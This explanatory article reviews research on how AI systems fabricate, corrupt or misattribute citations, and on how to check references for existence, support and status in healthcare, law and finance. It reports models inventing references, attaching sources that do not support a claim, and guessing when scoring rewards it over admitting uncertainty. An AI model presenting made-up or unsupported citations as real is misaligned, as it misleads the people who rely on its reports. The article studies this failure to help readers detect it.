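# Checking the citations in AI-generated analysis for healthcare, law and finance

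## What does a citation promise, and in what ways can it fail?

A citation points from a claim to a source, so that a reader who doubts the claim can check it. It can be an entry in a reference list, the name of a court case, a footnote or a web link. Medicine, law and finance all depend on citations. AI systems now write reports, briefs and clinical summaries with citations attached, sometimes in great numbers. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) counted an average of 113 links per question from one of Google's research systems.

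Verifying a citation involves three checks. An existence check tests whether the cited work is real and correctly described. A support check tests whether the source states or implies the claim. A status check tests whether the source still stands, since journals retract papers, higher courts overrule judgments and companies restate their accounts. None of these checks establishes whether the claim itself is true.

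The systems that write these reports run on language models, which are AI systems trained on a large body of writing to produce text by predicting what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are familiar examples.

### Where a model's citations come from

A language model can predict the next word without a source. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025), a survey of 134 papers, distinguishes three main ways a model can supply one, with some finer divisions.

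Without documents to consult, a model can write a citation from memory, generating it from learned patterns as it does any other text. Academic references follow a rigid format, and according to *GhostCite* (2026), a model imitates that format so easily that a made-up reference looks just like a real one.

A model can also cite documents that it receives before it writes. A program searches a collection or the web and passes the results to the model, a step called retrieval. This design is the most common in the survey, used by 58% of the approaches that use outside documents. A deep research agent takes it furthest by running many searches by itself and writing a long report with citations.

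A system can also add citations after the model has drafted its answer, by searching for sources that fit the sentences already written. Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, compared this with citing during the writing, using one small model for nearly all the tests. Adding citations afterwards generally captured more of the relevant sources, while citing during the writing was more precise on short factual claims.

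A careful human author reads a source, makes a claim based on it, and then cites it. A model that writes the claim first and finds a source afterward reverses this order, and retrieving documents first does not guarantee that the claim comes from them. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) describes post-rationalization, in which a model answers from memory and then attaches a document that seems to fit. Asked for the capital of Germany, a model might answer from memory and then cite a page on Berlin's government or, just as readily, one on its nightlife, because both contain the word "Berlin". In the paper's experiment, up to 57% of citations were post-rationalized.

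Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside one small model for the mechanism that produces citations. They ran each question twice, once with a document that held the answer and once with an unrelated document, and swapped internal signals between the two runs to see which ones turned the citation on or off. Whether the model cited the document depended largely on whether a name in the question also appeared in it. Each question asked for a single fact, and larger models may work differently. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a citation as a record of where a claim came from. This is less of a problem for someone checking the claim, because a page can support a claim whether or not the model used the page.

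### How a citation fails

Take an invented example. An AI-written briefing on a made-up company, Marrowby Pumps, contains the sentence "Revenue grew 12% in 2025" and a link to the company's annual report for that year. The statement and its source together form a claim-citation pair, which is the unit that a support check judges. (Finding the pairs takes some judgment of its own. When one link stands at the end of a paragraph, a checker has to decide how many of the sentences before it the link covers.)

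Much of the literature calls any citation failure a "hallucination". *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?* (2026) uses the word for three separate problems: wrong details on a real publication, references that match no publication, and findings credited to a paper that does not contain them. Each needs a different check. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, offer a useful order for checking, from easiest to hardest: whether the link opens, whether the page is on the topic, and whether it supports the facts attributed to it. The failures below roughly follow that order, with others added at the beginning and end.

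The most obvious failure is the **fabricated reference**, a citation to a work that does not exist. The Marrowby briefing might cite an "Investor Factbook 2025" that the company never issued. An existence check catches this, and Wallat and colleagues call such references relatively easy to spot, but only a reader who checks will find them. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 New York case, lawyers filed a submission citing at least six non-existent court decisions that ChatGPT had supplied. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database of court rulings, also lists a false quotation and seven misrepresentations of case law in its entry for that case, so one document can contain several kinds of failure.

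A **corrupted reference** points to a real work but gets details wrong, such as the author, year, journal or identifier. For example, the briefing might cite Marrowby's real annual report under the wrong year. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) graded references field by field and separated values a model had invented from values that belonged to another real work. They found two patterns. In one, a single field is wrong, and the reader loses a few minutes. In the other, the author, title and venue are all wrong because the model has substituted a different work.

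The existence check covers both patterns and is fairly mechanical, since publishers' databases hold the correct value for each field. The boundary between corruption and fabrication is less clear. *CiteCheck* (2026) sorts citations by severity into exact matches, minor corruptions and major fabrications, and presents its test as a complement to checking the claim itself.

Clicking on a **dead link** shows that it is dead, but not why. Marrowby may have moved its reports when it redesigned its website, or the model may have made up a plausible address. To distinguish the two, Rao and colleagues check the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. If the archive holds a copy, the page once existed and the link is stale; if not, they class the address as hallucinated. Because the archive has gaps, *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026), which applies the same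 test, treats a missing copy as a sign of likely invention, not as proof.

Software can also mark a good link as dead, because many publishers' sites block automated visitors but open normally for a person. This is a false positive, a sound citation that a checker wrongly flags as bad. An **irrelevant link** opens normally, in this case to Marrowby's careers page. Only a support check reveals the problem, though here a glance at the page is enough.

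An **unsupported citation** is harder to find. The source is real and usually on the right subject, but it does not support the claim. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) sorts these into nine kinds, and the Marrowby sentence can illustrate most of them. The annual report might show growth of 2%, or a fall. The 12% might be a competitor's figure, or it might cover only Marrowby's European division, in which case the briefing has over-generalised. If the briefing adds that hospitals drove the growth and the report never mentions hospitals, the source supports only half the sentence. Or the report might contain no growth figure.

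Liu and colleagues found published examples of every kind of citation error except their catch-all category, but two researchers who labelled the same citations did not always agree on the kind of error. Such errors predate AI. Jergas's 2015 review, which Liu and colleagues summarise, estimated the rate of quotation errors in the medical literature at about a quarter.

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) gives a rule for deciding whether a source supports a claim, and later work often uses a similar one. The claim passes if a typical reader would agree with it after "according to this source" is added in front. The reader may do some reasoning. If Marrowby's report gives revenue of £200 million for 2024 and £224 million for 2025, it supports a claim of 12% growth even though that percentage appears nowhere in it. But the source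 must support the whole claim. In one of the paper's examples, an answer that dates the opening of the New York subway to "late 1904" fails because the source gives only the year. The rule can be applied by a person or by an LLM judge, which is a language model that grades text.

Lawyers also need a cited source to apply to the legal question. *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), a study of AI tools for legal research, counts an answer as misgrounded if it cites a source that does not apply, such as a judgment from the wrong jurisdiction, even when the wording matches. Such a citation can still pass a computer scientist's support check.

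A citation can also fail because its **source is out of date or withdrawn**. Suppose Marrowby restates its accounts six months later and cuts its 2025 growth figure from 12% to 6%. The original report is still online and still gives 12%, so the citation passes the existence and support checks, and only a status check finds the restatement. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, describes a real case from European Union law. The French text of a 2002 directive first required certain records to be kept for at least one year, and an official correction changed this to two years. Anyone who checks a claim of "one year" against the original text will find the same error there.

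The text alone gives little indication of which version of a passage is the corrected one. When Gracia showed five language models the published and corrected versions of 59 such passages side by side, they chose the corrected version 53% of the time, close to chance. Once each version carried its date and a label marking the correction, the four larger models chose correctly in 99–100% of cases. Retractions are also hard to detect from the text. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, asked three models without web access about 161 well-known retracted articles, and over 80% of the answers were that the article had not been retracted. The stated reason was often that the title and abstract did not mention a retraction.

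Checking a source's status also requires looking at how the writer uses it. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) proposes penalising an AI system for relying on a retracted paper without a warning, but not for discussing the retraction neutrally.

The last type of failure is a **source that is itself wrong**. Marrowby's finance director has booked sales that never took place, and nobody has found out. The annual report exists, the citation describes it correctly, the report supports the 12%, and the company has not restated it. The citation passes all three checks even though the claim is false. To catch this, a reader needs independent evidence, such as tax filings or customers' payments.

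### Support and truth

Rashkin and colleagues told their raters to ignore whether a source was correct or trustworthy, and to leave that to a separate task. Other researchers name their tests less precisely. The hardest test that Onweller and colleagues apply is called "Fact Check", though it only compares each claim with the cited page. A high score means that the cited pages support the claims, but the pages may still be wrong.

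For the invented Marrowby sentence, the two questions combine like this:

| | Revenue really grew 12% | Revenue did not grow 12% |
|---|---|---|
| **The cited document supports 12%** | The claim is true and the citation is sound. | The company misreported its sales. The claim passes a support check and is false. |
| **The cited document does not support 12%** | The figure is right, but the link leads to a report on staffing. | The figure is wrong, and the citation gives no ground for it. |

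Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* suggests that when a legal research tool describes a rule correctly but cites a real case that does not establish it, the error may be more pernicious than an invented case. This is plausible because an invented case is exposed the first time anyone looks it up, while a real case can be found, and a lawyer who recognises the rule as correct has little reason to read further. The person who must act on the analysis also cannot tell the two boxes in the bottom row of the table apart from the citation alone. To do so, they would have to repeat the research that the citation was supposed to save them.

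Checking a citation does not catch a false claim that the source supports. A bank that lends to Marrowby because its annual report shows 12% growth may lose its money however carefully its analyst read the report. Some evaluations therefore judge the source as well as the answer. In *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026), five experts scored whole answers in Icelandic and separately flagged any web source they found untrustworthy or irrelevant, so that researchers could examine whether a good answer can rest on a bad source. Unlike a reader whose citation led nowhere, the bank knows which document the figure came from and who signed it, so when the fraud comes out it can find every other decision that relied on the same report.

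## Why do language models cite sources that do not exist?

A fabricated reference usually has the same parts as a real one: authors, a year, a title, a journal, a volume and page numbers. Some of these parts may be real. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (Niimi, 2025) traces the parts of one such reference. Asked for papers on a marketing technique called RFM analysis, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 cited a 2010 article by Chitturi, Raghunathan, Sciandra and Sikora, "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making", in the *Journal of Direct, Data, and Digital Marketing Practice*. No such article exists, but Chitturi and Raghunathan are real authors. "RFM and CLV" seems to come from the title of a different paper, and the journal name from a third. The rest of the title and the numbers don't match anything.

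### How a model assembles a reference

A model writes a reference a small piece at a time, and each piece is a likely continuation of the text so far. A request for marketing papers makes the names of marketing scholars likely, so the model writes one of those names first. That name makes certain co-authors likely. The model then adds a plausible year for the topic, a title that suits the topic, a journal that suits the title, and a volume number that suits the journal.

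If the training text contained the whole reference many times, one continuation is much more likely than the others at every step, and the model reproduces the real reference. Otherwise, many continuations are about equally likely, and the model still writes one of them. The model never compares the finished reference with a list of real publications. The result looks genuine because its parts fit together, which is mostly what a reader can judge by eye.

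More training does not simply remove the problem. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain why by comparing two tasks: writing true statements, and labelling statements as true or false. Suppose a model has to label a mixture, half of it true statements and half plausible false ones. A model that wrote only true statements would do well, because it would give the true ones a higher probability. Conversely, a model that labels badly will also write falsehoods. They proved that

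error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in labelling − (number of true statements ÷ number of false ones) − δ

where δ measures a mismatch between the model's probabilities and its training text, and is normally small after the first stage of training. The ratio is small too for many facts. A person has one birthday and 364 dates that are wrong, and no pattern links the person to the date, so a model that has not learned the date can only guess. Volume and page numbers look like facts of the same sort, since nothing in a paper's subject reveals that it starts on page 137.

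*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) had already set a lower bound on such errors, giving references to non-existent articles as one example. The bound depends on how many facts appear only once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear there exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after the first stage of training. Much the same applies to a paper that few people cite.

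None of this makes fabrication inevitable, because a model that always answered "I don't know" would make no errors. But developers then tune their models, and most of the tests they use to compare them give a point for a right answer and nothing for a blank or an "I don't know", so a guess can only help the score. Kalai and colleagues asked three models, none of which searched the web, for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. The models gave three different titles, years and universities, and every title and year was wrong.

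Language models carry some internal information about what they can recall. *Do I Know This Entity?* found signals inside models that mark whether a name is familiar and affect whether a model answers or invents. These signals may not help much with citations, because a model can recognise an author without having any record of the paper. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, found that invented references in published papers disproportionately credit already prominent scholars, which would fit that explanation.

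### Why well-known papers come out better

Niimi asked GPT-4.1 for five papers on each of twenty computer science topics and checked all 100 references by hand. Only 15 were entirely correct. Another 68 referred to real papers but had some details wrong, and 17 matched no known paper. For the real papers, accuracy rose with the logarithm of the paper's citation count (a correlation of 0.75). Accuracy turned upward at about 90 citations, and near-perfect references began to cluster at about 1,200.

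Near-perfect copies become common at that second figure, but errors still occur well above it. One generated reference to a paper with over 12,000 citations had the right title and first author but the wrong journal and year (2023 instead of 2020).

The parts of a reference also become reliable at different citation counts. Titles and first authors improved at lower counts, while co-authors and journals stayed poor until a paper had about 1,000 citations. People mention a famous paper by its title and first author in blogs and lectures, but they rarely give its volume number. Accuracy on the year hardly depended on citations, which Niimi attributes to the model estimating the year from when the topic was active rather than recalling it for the individual paper.

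Heavily cited papers can also lead to errors. One reference in Niimi's sample gave the title "Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives" with the author list from a heavily cited paper on generative adversarial networks, a technique for producing images. That paper's lead author had published two well-known papers with almost identical titles, and others had written surveys with similar wording. The model had apparently blended them.

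Niimi's sample is small and comes from one model. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, found a similar pattern on a much larger scale, with 38 models and 8,913 references. They asked each model for ten references on each of 24 topics, from broad subjects with millions of publications to narrow ones with fewer than 50. For 16 of the models they fitted the formula

quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

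Here P is the number of parameters in the model (the values adjusted during training), S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps the result between 0 and 1. The other three letters are constants fitted to the data. In the middle of the curve, a model ten times larger scored about 0.22 higher in quality within three of the four model families, and having ten times as many works on the topic added about 0.08. Size and topic together accounted for 60% of the variation.

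Smith and colleagues explain this in terms of signal and noise. A model has to store more facts than it has separate room for, so the facts interfere with one another. Repetition in the training text strengthens a fact's signal, and larger models have less interference. They present this explanation as one that fits the data, though others might too. A larger literature complicates this explanation because it contains more papers to remember as well as more repetition of the famous ones.

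Fabrication rates also vary by topic outside computer science. In an experiment by Linardon and colleagues, which Naser summarises in a paper discussed below, GPT-4o fabricated 6% of its references on major depressive disorder but 28–29% on less familiar conditions such as body dysmorphic disorder.

In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) examined which parts of a citation models get wrong, using nine fairly small open models and 108,000 references on computer science. When asked for 15 references at once, the models got the authors right less than 14% of the time, and at most 8% of references were correct in every detail. The first two references in a list were the most accurate, and citation style made no measurable difference. It is less clear whether longer requests are always worse, because Rao and Callison-Burch cite a benchmark of 13 models that found no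 consistent relationship between error rates and the number of references requested.

Chen and colleagues then examined the internal signals of one of the models. A detector trained on these signals could recognise wrong author names but did little better than chance on wrong titles, and the same held for other pairs of fields. They also identified 224 internal units, out of nearly 1.8 million, associated with wrong titles. Switching these off raised title accuracy from 76.3% to 82.8% in a small test, and amplifying them fourfold cut it to 4.7%. The model may handle the fields partly separately, which would help explain why a correct title so often appears above the wrong authors.

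### How often it happens without search

For *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* (2026), Seifi and Seyfi asked GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 for papers on neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with brain injuries, strokes and severe seizures. On 10 March 2026, they requested ten papers from 2020 or later on each of ten topics and told the models not to fabricate any. They used the paid web versions with search switched off.

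Two specialists looked up all 300 references in PubMed (the main database of medical research), Google Scholar and two other services, without knowing which model had written each one. They scored each reference from 0 (fully accurate) to 3 (completely fabricated), and agreed on 95.3% of them. Of the 300 references, 165 (55.0%) contained an error and 85 (28.3%) were fabricated.

| | Any error | Major error or fabrication | Fabricated |
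|---|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek-V3** | 23% | 10% | 8% |
| **GPT-5.3** | 69% | 44% | 27% |
| **Grok-4** | 73% | 66% | 50% |

DeepSeek-V3's lead is statistically clear, but the gap in fabrication between GPT-5.3 and Grok-4 is not once the analysis accounts for how errors tend to cluster within the same reference list.

Fabrication rates also differed by topic. Half of the references on monitoring the brain with several instruments at once were fabricated, compared with 6.7% of those on managing blood pressure after a brain haemorrhage. Seifi and Seyfi point out that large, famous trials dominate the literature on blood pressure, while there is less research on monitoring and its terminology varies. That agrees with the work on well-known papers, but each model answered each topic only once, and the results vary widely. Grok-4 made no errors on raised pressure in the skull, where GPT-5.3 got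 nine out of ten references wrong, but it made errors in every reference on two other topics.

The researchers also checked identifiers, the codes that lead to a publication's page in a database. Of the fabricated references, 54.1% had no identifier, compared with 26.0% of the rest. Seifi and Seyfi suggest that GPT-5.3 and Grok-4 tend to leave out a number when they have little basis for one. Part of the gap arises because these two models fabricated more references and also omitted identifiers more often overall. Within Grok-4's output the gap is smaller, with identifiers missing from 60% of fabricated references and 48% of the rest. DeepSeek-V3 gave an identifier for all eight of its fabricated references.

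Another 42.4% of the fabricated references had a wrong or broken identifier, and three of the 85 (3.5%) had one that resolved correctly, so a working identifier did not guarantee that the reference was real. Those three seem to conflict with the study's definitions, which required a correct identifier to lead to a publication with the cited title and authors.

These results come from asking models to recall recent papers in a narrow specialty from memory, which is close to the hardest case. They are weak evidence of how models have changed over time. In a 2023 study by Walters and Wilder, 18% of GPT-4's references were fabricated, lower than the 27% for the much newer GPT-5.3, but that study covered 42 topics from many disciplines.

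A larger audit, *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026), allows a fairer comparison between models. Naser gave the same prompts to ten small or mid-sized models from six companies, all without web search. The prompts covered about 100 topics in four fields. Some asked for recent papers and others for the most influential ones, and Naser ran each prompt three times. Software compared the resulting 69,557 citations with three databases of publications, gave each a score out of 100 based mainly on the title, and counted any that scored below 80 as hallucinated.

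By that measure, the rates ranged from 11.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Anthropic's Haiku 4.5. The rate was 26.6% in language technology and AI, 39.4% in biomedicine, 41.8% in climate and environmental science and 50.1% in structural engineering. Naser attributes the differences between fields to training data, since AI researchers post most of their work openly online and structural engineers publish mainly in subscription journals. Every model did worse when asked for recent papers.

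These rates overstate how many citations the models invented. Of the citations the software counted as hallucinated, 58.3% scored between 65 and 79. Naser had another model look up a sample of 75 of these on the web, and 71 were real. Lowering the cut-off to 65 reduces the rates to 9.3%–23.8%. Only 6.0% of the hallucinated citations resembled no known publication.

But another feature of the design probably lowered the overall average, because some prompts gave the model a list of real papers to choose from. The average of about 42% appears to include these much easier prompts, since the rates for prompts about recent papers (74.1%) and influential papers (55.0%) are both well above it.

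Naser also concludes that models fabricate citations only when asked for them, because none appeared in 3,030 answers to a control prompt. But that prompt told the models not to cite anything, so the result mainly shows that they followed the instruction.

The audit describes two ways to filter out invented references without looking anything up. The first is to keep only references that at least three models give for the same request. Software could match 95.6% of these to a real publication, compared with 16.5% of those that only one model gave. The second is to give one model the same request three times and keep only references that appear at least twice, which raised the share matched to a real publication from 28.6% to 88.9%. Both work because an invented reference tends to differ each time, while a memorised one recurs.

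If these figures include the prompts with supplied lists, they will make agreement between models look more informative than it is, because the models were copying from the same list. Models from one company also overlap heavily in what they cite, so agreement between two of them is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated models. The rules favour famous papers and would exclude a real but obscure paper that only one model recalls, though it may be the one a researcher needs.

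Newer models did not always have lower fabrication rates. The rate fell from 45.3% to 11.4% between GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini, but rose from 48.8% to 56.8% between Haiku 3.5 and Haiku 4.5. The GPT-5 models also gave far fewer citations than most of the others, so GPT-5-mini's lower rate may simply come from leaving out uncertain citations. Naser left out the largest models of the time, and neither this audit nor the neurocritical care study includes any model from late 2026. Larger models recall more, so the newest ones probably fabricate less on familiar topics, but the Haiku result is a reason not to assume this.

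### What changes when a system can search

A system that retrieves documents before it answers can copy a reference from a real record. *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias* (Kang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested five systems, including one of this kind, OpenEvidence, which searches the medical literature. The researchers asked each system ten questions that parents had picked about surgery for hypospadias, a malformation of the penis, and requested sources each time. They ran the test in April 2025 on the free web versions, so the results describe older systems as the public would have used them.

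| | Citations | Verifiable | Fabricated | Vague mention of a guideline | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenEvidence** | 47 | 47 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Gemini-2.5-Pro** | 40 | 3 | 0 | 34 | 3 |
| **DeepSeek** | 39 | 4 | 13 | 20 | 2 |
| **ChatGPT-4o** | 33 | 5 | 5 | 21 | 2 |
| **Zhipu Qingyan** | 17 | 0 | 4 | 10 | 3 |

All 47 of OpenEvidence's references were verifiable. Gemini-2.5-Pro also fabricated nothing, but mostly because it named guidelines in general terms, which gives a reader little to look up. DeepSeek fabricated 13 of 39 citations, and this rate understates the problem because only 19 of the 39 were specific enough to be right or wrong. In the neurocritical care study, however, a DeepSeek model had the lowest fabrication rate, so a good result on one test doesn't reliably predict a good result on another.

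OpenEvidence differs from the other systems in more than its access to documents, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of retrieval. Eight clinicians reviewed the answers and raised nine severe safety flags, five of them against OpenEvidence, even though its references were real. For example, it recommended routine hormone treatment before surgery for a mild form of the condition, contrary to European guidelines. DeepSeek, which fabricated the most references, had no severe flags.

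General-purpose chatbots can now search too, but they don't do so for every question. In *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, Bernstein, Bol and colleagues (2026) tested the paid version of ChatGPT in February and March 2026 with search available. They turned 70 recommendations from American orthopaedic guidelines into questions, and five medical students each asked ChatGPT all 70. The 350 answers contained 2,736 references.

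Of these, 7.13% were fabricated. That is much lower than most of the rates for recall from memory, and even it may be an overestimate, because the count included real works that PubMed does not list. Corrupted references were far more common. Only 49.34% of references were correct in all seven details that the students checked, and only 8% of answers had no errors in any reference. The PubMed number was wrong in 37% of references. The title was wrong in 31%, often because ChatGPT had shortened it or merged it with a similar title. As in Niimi's test, references to distinctive and well-established papers seemed to be more accurate.

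Bernstein and colleagues did not record when ChatGPT searched the web, so their figures mix answers from memory with answers from searches. The errors seem to cluster in certain answers. A typical answer had eight references, and if each had an independent 49% chance of being correct, fewer than 1% of such answers would be free of errors. The actual figure was 8%. ChatGPT may have searched for some questions and relied on memory for others, which would explain the difference, but the test cannot confirm this.

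Even when a system does search, the model usually writes out the reference itself. *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026) warns that connecting a model to a database is not enough, because the model can still change an author or a number while processing the search results.

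## When the source is real, how often does it support the claim?

When a model searches the web, most of its links lead to real pages. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* found that only 1–2% of links in chatbot answers were hallucinated. It is much less certain that the linked page supports the sentence citing it. Published support rates for well-known systems range from about a third to over 90%, and much of that variation comes from differences in how researchers count support.

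### Scoring 14 models

In May 2026, Onweller and colleagues at the accounting and consulting firm PwC in the US compared 14 models on this question. They took 130 research questions from *DeepResearch Bench* (2025), a collection of long research tasks, and BrowseComp, a collection of questions about facts that are hard to find online. For each question, an agent with web search wrote a report. It was instructed to use a fixed citation format and do a minimum amount of searching.

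Ordinary software then parsed each report, without help from a language model. It found the links, split the text into sentences and paired each sentence with its citation. When a link stood at the end of a passage, the software applied it to all the preceding sentences that had no link of their own. It then fetched every cited page, and each claim-citation pair received three yes-or-no scores:

- **Link Works**: the page opens. Missing pages, paywalls and timeouts fail.
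- **Relevant Content**: the page is on the topic, according to an LLM judge that reads up to 5,000 characters of it.
- **Fact Check**: the page supports the claim or is consistent with it, again according to an LLM judge. The pair fails if the page contradicts the claim or doesn't contain it, or if the judge is uncertain.

The last column below shows the expected number of unsupported citations in a report with 40 claim-citation pairs, calculated from each Fact Check rate as 40 × (1 − support rate).

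| | Link Works | Relevant Content | Fact Check | Unsupported out of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.5** | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% | 9 |
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% | 12 |
| **GPT-5.2** | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% | 16 |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** | 99.2% | 89.8% | 58.7% | 17 |
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% | 18 |
| **Codex** | 96.9% | 91.9% | 54.1% | 18 |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.5** | 98.9% | 88.3% | 51.8% | 19 |
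| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% | 21 |
| **GPT-5.4** | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% | 21 |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 94.7% | 82.9% | 45.2% | 22 |
| **GPT-5 Mini** | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% | 24 |
| **Pixtral Large** (open) | 100.0% | 64.9% | 51.4% | 19 |
| **Llama 4 Maverick** (open) | 80.8% | 60.6% | 34.3% | 26 |
| **OSS-120B** (open) | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% | 30 |

For the 11 frontier models, the links worked at least 94% of the time and the pages were on topic at least 80% of the time, but the pages supported the claims only 39% to 77% of the time, depending on the model. A reader who clicks a few links and sees the right subject on each page therefore learns little about whether the claims are supported. GPT-5.4 had one dead link in 2,159 checks, but more than half of its pairs failed Fact Check.

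Even at the best rate in the table, a long report would contain several unsupported citations. If failures are independent, each source would need to support its claim about 98.3% of the time for a report with 40 citations to have an even chance of containing no unsupported ones. Failures probably cluster in certain reports, which would make fully supported reports somewhat more common than the independence assumption implies.

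The three open models often failed to produce a cited report. Pixtral Large produced one for 17% of questions, so its scores are based on very few reports.

Onweller and colleagues also argue that models which cite more are less accurate, but the evidence is mixed. GPT-5 Mini produced the most cited passages (1,272) and had the lowest support rate of the frontier models, while the Claude models scored better on average. These companies' models differ in many other ways, so the number of citations may not explain the gap. In a later version of *DeepResearch Bench*, Google's Gemini Deep Research had about 165 supported citations per task and OpenAI's Deep Research had about 40, but Gemini's accuracy was slightly higher (78.3% against 75.0%).

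Those figures also show why an accuracy rate alone can mislead. At 78.3% accuracy, a report with 165 supported citations would also contain roughly 46 unsupported ones. A report from the OpenAI product would contain about 13 unsupported citations.

### Does more searching make citations worse?

To test the effect of search depth, the PwC team capped the number of tool calls (searches and other actions) that two models could make, using seven caps from 2 to 150. Scores for links and relevance stayed above 92% at every cap, but support fell as the cap rose.

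| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| **2** | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| **10** | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| **30** | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| **50** | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| **70** | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| **100** | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| **150** | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The paper reports that the support rate fell by an average of about 42%, measured in percentage points. GPT-5.4's rate fell by 62 points, or 79% of its starting rate, and Opus 4.6's fell by 22 points, or 28%. In a report with 40 citations, the number of unsupported ones would rise from about 9 to 33 for GPT-5.4 and from 8 to 17 for Opus 4.6.

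Half of GPT-5.4's fall comes between 2 and 10 calls and a third between 100 and 150, with little change in between. Opus 4.6 declines gradually and has almost levelled off by 50 calls.

The first points on both curves may be unreliable. The paper gives no sample sizes for this test, but an agent limited to two calls can't collect many sources, and 78.6% could be 11 supported pairs out of 14 (or 22 out of 28). With only 14 pairs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 52% to 92%, so the size of the early drop would be very uncertain. The consistent direction across seven settings in both models is better evidence than any single figure.

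The results also don't quite match the main comparison. In that comparison, GPT-5.4 scored 47.7%, higher than its score at any cap of 10 or more, while Opus 4.6 scored 54.2%, lower than its score at every cap. Something other than search depth, perhaps the choice of questions, moved the scores by several points in each direction.

Onweller and colleagues attribute the decline to information overload, in which a model mixes up passages more easily the more of them it has to combine. That is plausible, but the test can't separate it from other causes. An agent with more material may write longer passages, and the study's pairing rule would then match more sentences to the link at the end of each passage. Measured support would fall even if the sentence next to each link were as well supported as before.

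Another possible cause is how agents pass information to each other. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) studied three open-source research systems in which separate agents search, take notes and write the report. They checked each agent's sentences against the information that agent had received. Agents that summarised one document at a time got between 0.9% and 14.9% of their sentences wrong. In Nvidia's AI-Q system, an agent that summarised all the results of a search together got 62.0% wrong, and the agent that turned those summaries into research notes got 70.8% wrong.

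When Hirsch and colleagues gave AI-Q's final writer short extracts from the original pages instead of those notes, the share of its citations that supported their claims rose from 87.6% to 94.1%. If their explanation also holds for the PwC agents, repeated condensing lowers the share of supported citations, and a system could avoid this while still searching widely.

More recently, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) measured how far reports overstate their evidence in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*. Systems that cited more documents tended to overstate more, but within any one system, the number of documents had almost no correlation with overstatement (0.03). This counts against a simple rule that more sources mean worse citations, but the study did not vary the search limit, so it did not directly test the PwC finding.

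It is safest for a reader to assume that a long search is no sign of reliable citations. A shorter search would not necessarily produce a better report, though, because a report based on two tool calls may contain very little.

### How far could the method lower the scores?

Several choices in the PwC study could make the citations look worse than a careful reader would find them. The paper doesn't include the information needed to correct for these choices exactly, but some arithmetic gives a rough estimate of their effect. The example here is Codex, which ranks in the middle of the 11 models with 54.1% support.

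The pairing rule may matter most. Suppose a third of Codex's pairs are sentences that inherited a link from later in the passage. In the extreme case, where none of those had support, the sentences with their own link would have a support rate of 54.1 ÷ ⅔, or 81%. If inherited sentences were supported half as often as the others, that rate would be 65%. The rule is defensible, since writers do use one reference for several sentences, and a sentence that no source covers is still a problem for the reader. But the study counts such a sentence as having a bad citation when its citation is missing.

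The study also checks each source separately. If a sentence takes one fact from each of two pages and cites both, neither page supports the whole sentence, so a strict judge would mark both citations as unsupported.

Counting "uncertain" as failure is the cautious choice for a reader who wants proof, but it combines uncertain cases with clear errors, and the paper doesn't report how many of each there were. If a quarter of Codex's failures were uncertain cases in which the page did support the claim, its true support rate would be about 66%.

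Page length may also have affected the results. The relevance judge was given at most 5,000 characters of each page, perhaps 800 words. The paper mentions no such limit for Fact Check. If there was one, Fact Check would have failed any claim whose evidence came later in the document, as figures in an annual report often do. The page would still have looked relevant, which would produce the pattern the study found.

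Then there is the judge itself, which the paper doesn't name. The team calibrated it by reviewing 50 to 100 of its judgments by hand, and they publish no rate of agreement. If the judge wrongly fails a share *a* of the supported claims and wrongly passes a share *b* of the unsupported ones, then

true support rate = (measured rate − *b*) ÷ (1 − *a* − *b*)

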